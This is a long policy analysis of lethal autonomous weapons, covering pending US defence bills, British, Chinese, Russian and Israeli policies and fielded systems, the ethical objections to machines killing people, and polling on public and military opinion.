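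Like the directive, the HALO Act treats people and objects differently. It would exempt defences against missiles and drones when there is too little time to approve each shot, but only if death or serious injury is not foreseeable. It would require senior review of some automatic defences that the directive exempts, if their field of fire included densely populated areas. It does not cover mines. Neither the HALO Act nor the Senate committee's bill would ban autonomous weapons for use against people.

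Neither is law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own defence bill in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-November the two chambers had still not agreed on a common text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disagreements over total spending and possible renewed military action against Iran. Democrats, who introduced most of the proposals to restrict military AI, will take control of both chambers in January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

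## Britain, China, Russia and Israel: stated policy and known weapons

None of these four countries has published a procedure as detailed as the American one for approving autonomous weapons. Their positions come from short policy papers, statements at the United Nations and remarks by ministers, which leave much open to interpretation. None has acknowledged fielding a weapon, other than a mine, that selects and attacks people on its own. In May 2026, however, a British minister said that Britain needed to be able to remove the person from the decision.

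### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

Britain's policy, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. According to an annex, a person could supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits beforehand. The ministry did not want to require live supervision in every case, because a ship might have to fire at a hypersonic missile faster than any sailor could react.

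Involvement therefore need not mean approving each target. A British soldier who sent a drone to attack anyone in a particular trench would be involved by setting its limits. The policy gives little guidance on how to judge whether that is appropriate to the context. British members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained about this lack of detail in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, though they thought it significant that the government recognised a line that weapons should not cross.

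Three months later, the ministry was asked in a written parliamentary question how officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie replied that officials were still working out what the phrase meant, and pointed to the legal reviews that international law requires for new weapons. Serving military lawyers carry out Britain's reviews, and their findings feed into the instructions for using each weapon. Those instructions, which the public would probably never see, could turn a vague policy into a firm rule, for example by forbidding a unit to switch on an automatic mode where civilians live.

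In 2024 the UK government told the United Nations that it had no "fully autonomous weapon systems". It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. It added that it did not intend to develop them and that no other state should develop them either.

This is the strongest moral language any of the four governments has used, but the promise is nearly circular because the definition depends on the government's own view of what human involvement is appropriate. If ministers decided that setting an area and a time limit was appropriate involvement for a drone that hunts soldiers, Britain could field the drone and still truthfully deny having fully autonomous weapons. The ministry's earlier doctrine, from 2017, had a similar effect through its high technical bar.

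### Removing the person "when required"

In an interview after a drone industry summit in Riga, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain also needed to be able to remove that person "when required" because adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". The Financial Times reported his comments in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, published in late May 2026.

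Carns maintained that this was consistent with existing policy. He was probably right about the written policy, since it accepts limits set in advance as a form of human involvement. His position is harder to reconcile with his first sentence, because there is not always a human in the loop if a commander can suspend the requirement for approval whenever the need seems great enough.

The newspaper also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. That would go further than Carns did and would contradict the 2022 policy, which requires some human involvement in every such weapon. Legal experts told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, warned that doing so could still put significant pressure on the rules about responsibility, foreseeability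 and the protection of civilians.

Carns added that some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. The article does not name one, but Brimstone, an anti-armour missile that British aircraft began carrying in 2005, fits the description. Its radar can search for vehicles that match a stored profile, and the aircraft's crew can program the missile to ignore anything outside a chosen area. As with Harpy, whether it counts as autonomous under the American directive depends on whether the crew has already found a particular group of targets, such as a column of tanks.

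Britain has fielded Brimstone, and Carns came close to acknowledging that missiles like it work without a person approving each target. But Brimstone attacks vehicles, and Carns did not say whether he also wanted to remove the person from decisions to attack people. A policy of removing the person "when required" could cover either kind of target.

Christian Enemark had already told Parliament that human control over a weapon is less meaningful if software can take over target selection at the flick of a switch, because people can give up control so easily. A choice about how to use a weapon is easier to change than its design. This objection applies to Carns's proposal, since a commander is most likely to want the person out of the loop in the middle of a battle, when there is least time to consider whether the software will work reliably.

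Western officials had in mind a recent accident on 7 May, when two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed the theory that jamming had confused the drones and that they had then locked on to the Latvian facility by themselves.

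Like Carns, a senior British military official wanted to reopen the question. In a lecture in London the previous December, the official warned that adversaries would probably use autonomous weapons in any conflict, and said machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine. The evidence from Ukraine is weaker than this claim implies, as the doubts about the Chasiv Yar test show. But a government that believes its enemies have such weapons may act on that belief even if it is false.

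### The review of regulation

In February 2026 the government started a review that the Financial Times linked to this debate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) is mainly about the safety and operating rules that apply when companies develop, test, manufacture and deploy drones. The ministry wanted a system "as permissive and simple as possible", and gave companies and others three weeks to send in examples of rules that delayed them or cost them money. The ministry did not ask whether a person should have to approve attacks, so the review's link to this debate is weaker than it looks.

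The ministry did invite evidence on any other "process, policy or regulation" that caused delay, so a drone company could have used the review to complain about the human involvement policy. Nothing suggests that the ministry meant to use the review to change that policy. UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told* reports that in July, when answering a question about testing, the defence industry minister, Luke Pollard, described the aim as easing the burden on industry.

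Ministers don't have to decide whether to let a drone select its own targets in war until it has done so successfully on a test range. Faster, easier testing could therefore bring that decision sooner.

### Project NYX and the Defence Investment Plan

Britain's spending plans give a better idea of what it is building. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), launched on 30 June, sets aside more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years. That includes at least £210 million for one-way attack drones, £150 million to start developing uncrewed ground vehicles, and £400 million for cheap expendable drones and weapons for the Army, commandos and special forces. Much of the rest will go to equipment that has little to do with killing people, including £1.1 billion for clearing sea mines.

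The most relevant project is NYX, which has £220 million to provide up to 24 armed drones by 2030. They will fly alongside the Army's Apache attack helicopters. *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), on the aviation site MiGFlug, claims that a line in the investment plan says at least some future weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. But the article does not quote the line, and the plan's descriptions of NYX do not support the claim.

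The UK government has described control over the NYX drones in different ways. In January 2026 its *Futuristic helicopter drones programme advances* promised "command rather than control", with AI making independent decisions within the limits of a mission. That could mean a drone that finds its own way around an air-defence battery, or one that decides for itself whom to attack. In May the Ministry of Defence's *British-based firms lead the way for Apache helicopter support drones* said more clearly that the drones would be "fully autonomous", meaning Apache pilots would not need to control them directly, but that a human would still make every decision that results in the use of weapons. The government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, released with the investment plan, said the drones would carry out precision strikes but did not mention who would approve them.

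The May statement is the most specific, and nothing in the June documents on NYX withdraws it. A strict reading rules out letting the drones choose whom to attack, because selecting a target is one of the decisions that lead to a weapon being used. A looser reading might allow a pilot to order a drone to attack anything hostile in a valley, since a human would have decided to attack. The contract for the drones' software, or the Army's instructions for using the drones, would show which reading is right.

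NYX does not yet qualify as an autonomous weapon at any level of evidence. In May the ministry chose four companies to develop designs: the British subsidiaries of Anduril and Thales, BAE Systems and Tekever. It planned to select up to two of them in the autumn to build prototypes.

Some other British projects could raise the question sooner. A new unit called Taskforce RAID has £100 million over four years to speed up military AI, and one of its four tasks is to develop swarms of AI-enabled drones. The investment plan also promises policy frameworks on the responsible use of AI, which could finally explain what human involvement is appropriate. But the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. The campaign group fears that the new name signals a change in the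 advice, though the name alone doesn't prove one. The plan also leaves out equipment the ministry considers too sensitive to discuss, including investments in the special forces, so Britain may have other projects of this kind that the plan doesn't mention.

### Andy Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister since the investment plan, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants countries to agree on this during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The first of the four principles in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.

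That principle, applied to weapons, would be stricter than the 2022 policy, because nobody can step in once a drone has lost its link. It would also rule out Carns's proposal, at least if taking the person out of the loop meant nobody could stop an attack.

But Burnham's main worry was that advanced AI systems would soon improve themselves without human direction. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports his aim as human control "at every level" of AI development, and does not mention weapons. He was not talking about drones with software that recognises trucks or soldiers, so his speech was not a new British policy on autonomous weapons.

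The British statements can be reconciled only because "human control" means something different in each. In the 2022 policy, setting a weapon's limits can count as human control. In the ministry's May statement about NYX, a human makes every decision that leads to the use of a weapon. Carns wanted a person in the loop by default, with the option of removing that person, and Burnham wants people always to be able to step in. A British diplomat who promotes Burnham's principle in 2027 can expect other governments to ask whether it applies to the British Army.

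### China's ban on "unacceptable" weapons

China is the only one of the four that has proposed banning a category of autonomous weapons, but the category is extremely narrow. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks, China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It defined an unacceptable weapon by five features, which it had first listed in 2018. The quadcopters reportedly tested near Chasiv Yar are a useful case to check against this definition, because they are as close to the popular idea of a killer robot as anything described so far.

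| Feature | What it means | The Chasiv Yar quadcopters, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably, though people chose the area |
| No way to stop it | Nobody can end the attack once it has begun | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills and maims whatever the conditions, situation or target | Arguable, since they attacked only inside one area |
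| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No sign of this |

If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would not cover the quadcopters, because they did not learn on their own. It would also exclude Harpy, which attacks only radars, and almost every other weapon in service. An engineer could also keep a weapon outside the ban by adding a timer that ends the search after 20 minutes, or an abort command that works as long as the radio link does.

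The fourth feature is the oddest, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons and a ban that applies only to them adds little. Armies also have no use for a drone that kills regardless of the target, since it would kill their own soldiers. The fifth feature would put off most commanders too, because they want to know what a weapon will do before they launch it.

China's description of acceptable weapons is much more demanding. Such weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, comply with the laws of war and allow people to suspend them at any time. A drone that goes on hunting soldiers after losing its radio link does not meet this standard, because nobody can suspend it. But it counts as unacceptable only if it is also indiscriminate and capable of learning. The weapons that most worry campaigners therefore fit neither of China's two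 categories.

The proposal may still be more than a diplomatic trick. China could widen the ban later by requiring any one of the five features instead of all of them, and its insistence that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time is stricter than British policy. But as it stands, the definition would barely restrict the Chinese military. In April 2018 China's delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but said the ban would not cover developing them. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, pointed out that on the same day China's air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms.

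### Chinese swarms and exported drones

China has tested large swarms in public. In 2017 the state-owned company CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, and in 2020 it showed a truck with 48 launch tubes releasing a swarm of one-way attack drones. These tests are good evidence that China can launch many drones at once and keep them in formation, but weak evidence about target selection, because drones can coordinate their positions by themselves while a person still chooses everything they attack.

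China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and four-legged robots at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. During an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese soldiers showed reporters a remotely controlled robot dog with a rifle on its back. Such a robot is plainly meant for use against people, but its human operator selects the targets.

Most of the armed drones China exports are also remotely piloted. Several Middle Eastern countries have bought large models such as the CH-4 and the Wing Loong, whose crews watch a video feed and choose the targets. But the Chinese company Ziyan advertised its Blowfish, a small armed helicopter, as able to carry out complex combat missions autonomously, including precision strikes. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as capable of full autonomy,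 including lethal strikes.

Esper chose the word "advertised", so his remark confirms only what the sellers promised. It does not show that a buyer has used a Blowfish this way, or that its software can tell a fighter from a civilian. He was also speaking for a rival government that wanted to contrast American ethics with Chinese ones. The Blowfish therefore belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder. No public evidence shows that the Chinese military itself has fielded an autonomous weapon for use against people, but that military reveals far less about its equipment than the British or American military does, so the lack of evidence is a weaker sign that it has none.

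### Russia's case for leaving the law alone

Russia argues that existing international law makes a new treaty unnecessary. In its papers for the United Nations talks, it accepts that people should remain in control of autonomous weapons but insists that each state should decide how. It also objects to "meaningful human control" as a standard, saying the phrase has no basis in law and only politicises the discussion.

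Like Britain and China, Russia uses a definition that works in its favor. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out combat or support missions without any involvement by an operator. Ordnance normally means bombs, shells, missiles and other munitions. A drone that destroys itself by hitting its target is hard to distinguish from a munition, so Russia could argue that none of its one-way attack drones are autonomous weapons, no matter how they choose their targets. The definition would still cover a robot tank that fires a gun and returns to base.

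Russia has also said that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change how an autonomous weapon operates and, if necessary, deactivate it. If the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, as Ukrainian investigators found, nobody could have deactivated them in flight, and their use would contradict Russia's stated policy. Russia could respond that the drones are ordnance rather than autonomous weapons, or that people had already chosen the petrol station as the target.

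There is more evidence of Russia using software to select targets in war than of Britain, China or Israel doing so. Besides the Molniya, Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U and some long-range drones as choosing their own targets. The Financial Times also includes the Lancet, a one-way attack drone that Russia is thought to use with advanced computer vision to strike autonomously, though it is unclear how much a person is involved. The Lancet is a weaker case than the V2U because its crews commonly use a second drone to spot the target.

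Russian companies and officials have tended to boast about autonomy rather than deny it. In 2017 the arms maker Kalashnikov announced a gun module that would use neural networks to identify targets and make decisions. In January 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, said that a robot vehicle called Marker would automatically find and hit American and German tanks in Ukraine. No evidence has emerged that it did. Such claims count as advertising, but they show that some prominent Russians expected autonomy to impress people.

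The POM-3 mine is still Russia's most overt example of a weapon that selects and attacks people without a human decision. Russia has not acknowledged an attack in which a drone selected a person.

### Israel's West Bank guns

Israel also opposes a new treaty. It has said at the United Nations talks that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, that human judgment will remain part of using them, and that better technology could reduce harm to civilians. Its position is close to the American one, but Israel has published nothing like Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't check which weapons would need approval or from whom.

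Israel has Harpy and remotely fired guns on the Gaza border. In 2022 its military also installed newer guns in the occupied West Bank, one set above a checkpoint in Hebron and another on a tower overlooking the al-Aroub refugee camp. The Associated Press reported that November that these guns fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinian protesters and used AI to follow their targets.

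The guns' Israeli maker, Smart Shooter, specialises in software that helps soldiers hit what they aim at. On its rifle sights, the soldier picks a target on the display, the software locks on to it, and the soldier holds down the trigger. The rifle fires only when the software calculates that the shot will hit, so the software controls the timing of the shot but not the choice of target. The company's chief executive, Michal Mor, said that a person also has to choose the target and the ammunition for the West Bank guns.

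If that is accurate, the guns are not autonomous weapons. The Israeli military said it was testing the Hebron gun for remote-controlled crowd dispersal, which did not include live fire. Israel could lift both limits. The company's remote weapon station can carry an ordinary rifle, and software that follows a person in a crowd already does part of the work of finding one.

The guns still matter because of their location. The South Korean border gun covers a strip of land that almost nobody may enter, but people in al-Aroub live under the tower. A gun there that selected its own targets would have to distinguish a stone-thrower from a child walking home from school, and no sensor profile reliably describes that difference.

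### Software that recommends targets to people

The most serious accusations about Israel's use of military AI concern intelligence software rather than weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that roughly one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

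Even if the magazine's account is correct, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it proposed names, an officer accepted them, and a pilot or gunner carried out the attack. A person it wrongly marked could still be attacked. Twenty seconds to review a name is longer than a Phalanx crew has to stop a shot, but an identification based on months of phone records is usually harder to check than that of an incoming missile.

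Britain is building broadly similar software. Its Digital Targeting Web will connect sensors to weapons through a shared network, at a cost of £1.8 billion over four years. Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped write the 2025 defence review, told MPs in July 2026 that AI would manage the data. He said the system would support decisions such as ranking targets and allocating them to weapons, with people supervising it.

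Drone Wars UK cites the American missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, as a warning. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a neighbouring naval site but had been walled off for at least nine years. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had to reassess more than a thousand possible targets within days, and that some relied too much on the AI in their targeting software. People approved the strike, so preventing it would have required a rule on how carefully they must check targets, not just a rule that a person must approve each attack.

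### Denied, reserved or defined away

For each state, the table gives the known weapon that comes closest to selecting and attacking people on its own, leaving out mines.

| State | Closest known weapon | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Armed drones for Apache helicopters, due by 2030 | None yet, as the drones are still being designed |
| China | The exported Blowfish | Advertised |
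| Russia | The V2U | Reportedly used |
| Israel | The West Bank guns | Fielded, but a soldier selects the target |

Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons, but as Carns states the policy, it also reserves the option of removing the person from the decision. China says it wants to ban such weapons but defines them so narrowly that the ban would exclude nearly all of them. Russia excludes ordnance from its definition, which could exempt drones that explode on impact, though it more often argues that existing law already covers the problem. Israel says that people decide whether to attack, but it opposes a treaty that would require them to.

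By Richard Price's test, the British denial is the best evidence of a norm, since a government that saw nothing wrong with these weapons would not tell other states never to build them. Carns's remark is evidence that the norm is weakening, because he made it to a newspaper under his own name and expected it to sound reasonable. Russian boasts about robots that hunt tanks suggest no embarrassment, but those robots target objects rather than people. None of the four governments has publicly claimed a right to let software choose which person to kill.

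The four countries' positions differ most on what a drone may do after it loses contact with its operator. British policy could let it continue within limits that a person set in advance. China's standard for acceptable weapons would not allow this, but the ban China has proposed would not cover such a drone. Russia could call it a munition and leave the matter to existing law, and Israel has published no rule.

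## The objections to machines killing people, and how widely they are shared

Governments avoid claiming a right to let software choose which person to kill, probably in part because most people oppose it when asked. Critics argue that the software will attack the wrong people, that nobody will be held responsible for its mistakes, and that killing this way is wrong even when the software makes no mistakes. Better engineering could resolve the first objection and better rules might resolve the second, but neither would address the third. In experiments, though, many people drop their opposition when told that the weapon would hit fewer civilians than a human pilot would.

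### Telling soldiers from civilians

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that software cannot do a soldier's job in close combat. A child crouching by a road, for example, may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos says soldiers infer what someone intends from context and behaviour, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He doesn't expect more data or computing power to give software that ability.

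The patterns may also be biased. JURIST cites a 2023 submission to the United Nations talks in which the State of Palestine warned that a weapon might treat every man of military age as a fighter.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people make terrible mistakes too, and Ramos's own story supports this point. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants a machine only to inform such a decision, not make it.

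*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how much human control a weapon needs, describes two mistaken attacks by American aircraft. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a fixed building that planners had mistaken for another target. In 1994 American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, and investigators counted 130 human errors behind the accident. The article argues that the embassy strike should have involved fairly little uncertainty, because the intended target was fixed and known. It considers autonomous weapons unsuitable for now for highly uncertain attacks, like the one on the moving, unidentified helicopters.

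The US government argued in its 2018 paper that automated targeting could reduce harm to civilians. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, similarly urged diplomats to focus on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on human control as such. This is a strong reply, since a mistaken attack does bystanders the same harm whether a person or a machine made the mistake. But it depends on the software making fewer mistakes than people in combat, and governments have published little that would allow anyone to check.

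### The same software in a trench and a town

Accuracy figures alone can mislead, because the harm also depends on how many civilians are nearby. Suppose, using invented figures, that software correctly flags 95 percent of soldiers and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilians, and that drones attack everyone it flags. The drones would attack more civilians in places where more civilians were present, as would happen with any imperfect system.

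| People in the area | Soldiers attacked | Civilians attacked | Civilians' share of those attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 soldiers, 10 civilians | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 soldiers, 100 civilians | 9.5 | 2 | 17% |
| 10 soldiers, 1,000 civilians | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. To lower the share in the last row to 17 percent, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate among civilians from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, when friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

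The same arithmetic applies to human operators. If an operator recognised 90 percent of the soldiers and mistook 4 percent of the civilians for soldiers, 31 percent of those attacked in the middle row would be civilians. The table is therefore an argument against sending any error-prone attacker, human or machine, into a crowd. It favours human operators only if they make fewer mistakes than machines.

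An average error rate can also hide who bears the risk. If 20 of the 100 civilians are men of military age, and the software flags a tenth of them and nobody else, its error rate is still 2 percent, but all of the mistakes fall on those men.

In The Blaze, Will Thibeau of the conservative Claremont Institute proposes letting commanders vary a weapon's autonomy by place, using three orders that air-defence units already follow. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may attack only targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may attack anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Thibeau would allow the two looser orders against warships in the Taiwan Strait, where civilian traffic would be light in a declared war zone. In central Tehran he would require "weapons hold", with a person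 authorising each attack.

The table supports the core of this idea, because the same software does far less harm where there are few civilians. But "weapons free" would be a disastrous order for a weapon that attacks people, because the weapon would no longer have to recognise someone as a soldier before attacking. With 10 soldiers and 10 civilians in the area, none of them friendly, half of those attacked would be civilians, instead of 2 percent. Thibeau would reserve the most permissive orders for places where targets are easy to tell apart, and his own example involves ships.

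Choosing the right place also does not protect soldiers who surrender. Suppose a trench holds 10 enemy soldiers, two of whom have put down their rifles to surrender, and there are no civilians for miles. The software still classifies all 10 as soldiers and has the usual 95 percent chance of flagging each one. On average the weapon attacks 9.5 people, and the law protects 1.9 of them, or 20 percent. That is a worse result than among 100 civilians, even though a commander would probably consider the trench an ideal place for an autonomous weapon.

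Ramos and Thibeau disagree less than their articles suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and Thibeau wants a person to approve attacks in cities. The hard case is in between, on an emptied stretch of front like the one near Chasiv Yar.

### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the second objection in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and the commander who launched it could not foresee or control this choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed. He argued that using such a weapon is therefore unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

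The usual reply is that the commander who launches the weapon is responsible. *Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports that some scholars would hold commanders and programmers to account if they disregarded the laws of war when using or designing the weapon. The scholar Marcus Schulzke points out that armies already share responsibility along a chain of command. Ramos did not fire the shots in Khowst, but he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Thibeau sees the same advantage in his proposal, because a named officer gives the order "weapons free".

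This works well when a commander has been reckless, for example by sending a drone into a busy town to hunt people, but less well after an honest mistake. A commander who checked the area and used a properly tested weapon has done nothing wrong, even if a software fault then causes the weapon to kill a prisoner.

But honest mistakes by people can leave the same gap. US Central Command disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdown of an American jet in 2003, although it said people had ordered the launch. Autonomous weapons would probably widen the gap, particularly if they keep no record of why they selected a target. A government could close it by making commanders answer for every death their weapons cause, but some commanders would then be blamed for deaths they could not have prevented, which is the unfairness Sparrow had in mind.

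### Killing without understanding

The third objection is that being killed by an algorithm violates human dignity. Frank Sauer, a researcher in Munich, argues that it matters to the person dying that a machine "has no conception of what its action means". Someone facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to a human soldier, who might look at an enemy and decide not to shoot.

Critics of the dignity argument point out that shells and mines don't understand what they do either, and doubt that the victim would care about the difference. Some also think dignity is too vague an idea to base a law on.

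Supporters of the objection can answer that an officer who understood what killing means chose where the shell would land, while nobody chooses the particular person an autonomous weapon kills. This distinguishes drones from shells but not from mines, because nobody chooses a mine's victim either. The answer is also weaker because artillery officers often fire at a map position without knowing who is there. A commander who sends a drone to attack anyone in a trench may know just as much about the people in it.

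The dignity argument is therefore hard to apply to all autonomous weapons without also condemning much ordinary artillery. It is most persuasive where the machine replaces someone who had a real chance to show mercy, such as a drone pilot watching a wounded man through the camera. Better software would reduce the worry about mistakes but not the objection about dignity, so a lasting taboo would have to rest on dignity or something like it.

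### What people tell pollsters

Ipsos has run the largest regular polls, for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It asked people how they felt about using weapons in war that are "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". Between November 2020 and January 2021, 61 percent of 20,505 adults in 28 countries were opposed and 21 percent were in favour, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Opposition was highest in Sweden, at 76 percent. India was the only country where a majority, 56 percent, supported the weapons.

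Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reported that opposition rose from 56 percent in January 2017 to 61 percent in late 2018. Opposition then stayed level. In the latest of these three polls, 54 percent of people under 35 were opposed, compared with 69 percent of those aged 50 to 74.

Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons, and they could give more than one. Two-thirds said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line. A little over half worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 percent worried about technical failures. Opponents made up 61 percent of the people polled, so about 40 percent of all respondents had a moral objection that better technology would not obviously remove.

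Two American polls from early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, found similar attitudes. One of them, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), covered 1,976 adults and was commissioned by a Washington think tank. It found that 79 percent agreed a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. While 21 percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49 percent wanted it to research them without deploying them. Among Republicans, 35 percent favoured deployment, compared with 16 percent of Democrats.

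ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 2,200 adults whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life in war, "without a human making the final decision". Fifty-seven percent said no and 29 percent said yes. The policy group that paid for the poll wants limits on military AI, and the question emphasizes the lack of a human decision, but the result is close to what Ipsos found with more neutral wording.

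*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a nine-country survey from the same months that gives a different impression. Ipsos asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each country, to rate six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The least popular use in every country was a defence system that automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives the averages for five of the countries.

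| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | An automatic defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

Many people evidently agreed with the principle and then accepted a weapon that seems to break it. This is partly because the question described a defensive system on a battlefield, and "enemy units" could mean tanks or missiles as easily as people. Some respondents may have pictured something like Phalanx. A drone that searches a town for individual fighters would probably have received less support.

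Jungherr and colleagues also found that the belief that AI benefits society predicted acceptance of the automatic system about four times as strongly as principled opposition predicted rejection of it. Unexpectedly, people who thought AI risky were more willing to accept the system, possibly because they thought their country needed whatever its rivals might build.

### How easily opinion moves

The political scientist Charli Carpenter was the first researcher to find wide American opposition to autonomous weapons. In her 2013 survey of 1,000 people, 55 percent were against them. The result also mattered legally, because the Martens Clause, part of the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners argue that weapons most people reject would violate it.

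In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, who later presented the Pentagon's revised directive, tested how firm that opposition was. Americans in his experiment became more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when that would protect American troops. He concluded that it was too early to invoke the public conscience against the weapons.

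Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that researchers can get almost any answer from people by leading them towards it first. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that asking a question without context also biases the answers, because people mix their feelings about autonomy with their feelings about weapons in general. Carpenter's method is better for finding out what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, while Horowitz's is better for predicting what they would think in a war, when their government would be telling them that the weapons save soldiers' lives.

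Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka avoided part of this problem by asking people to choose between two weapons. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force about to attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose software picks it. When respondents were given no further information, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone.

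Other participants first read figures on how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. Judging by the odds ratios Rosendorf and colleagues report, support for the autonomous drone rose to about 13 percent when the risks were equal and to about 60 percent when it was modestly safer. When it was much safer, support was only slightly higher, at around 65 percent. So about a third of participants still preferred the pilot after reading that he was much more likely to hit civilians. Some presumably objected on principle, and others may not have believed the figures.

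Accountability and dignity mattered much less. Reading that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate sample of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for an autonomous drone's mistakes, but those people were no less likely to choose the drone. Of the same group, 41 percent thought killing by a computer program was less ethical than killing by a human pilot, but 71 percent saw no difference in human dignity. Many people seem to share the intuition behind the dignity argument without thinking of it as a matter of dignity.

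Rosendorf and his colleagues later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and information about the risk of mistakes affected opinion similarly in all four countries. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, support was highest in China, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

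### What officers think

The few surveys available suggest that soldiers do not welcome autonomous weapons, even though such weapons could keep them out of danger. Carpenter wrote on the political science site Good Authority that serving members of the military and veterans opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did. Families of active-duty personnel were more supportive than the personnel were, perhaps because the families thought first of getting someone home alive.

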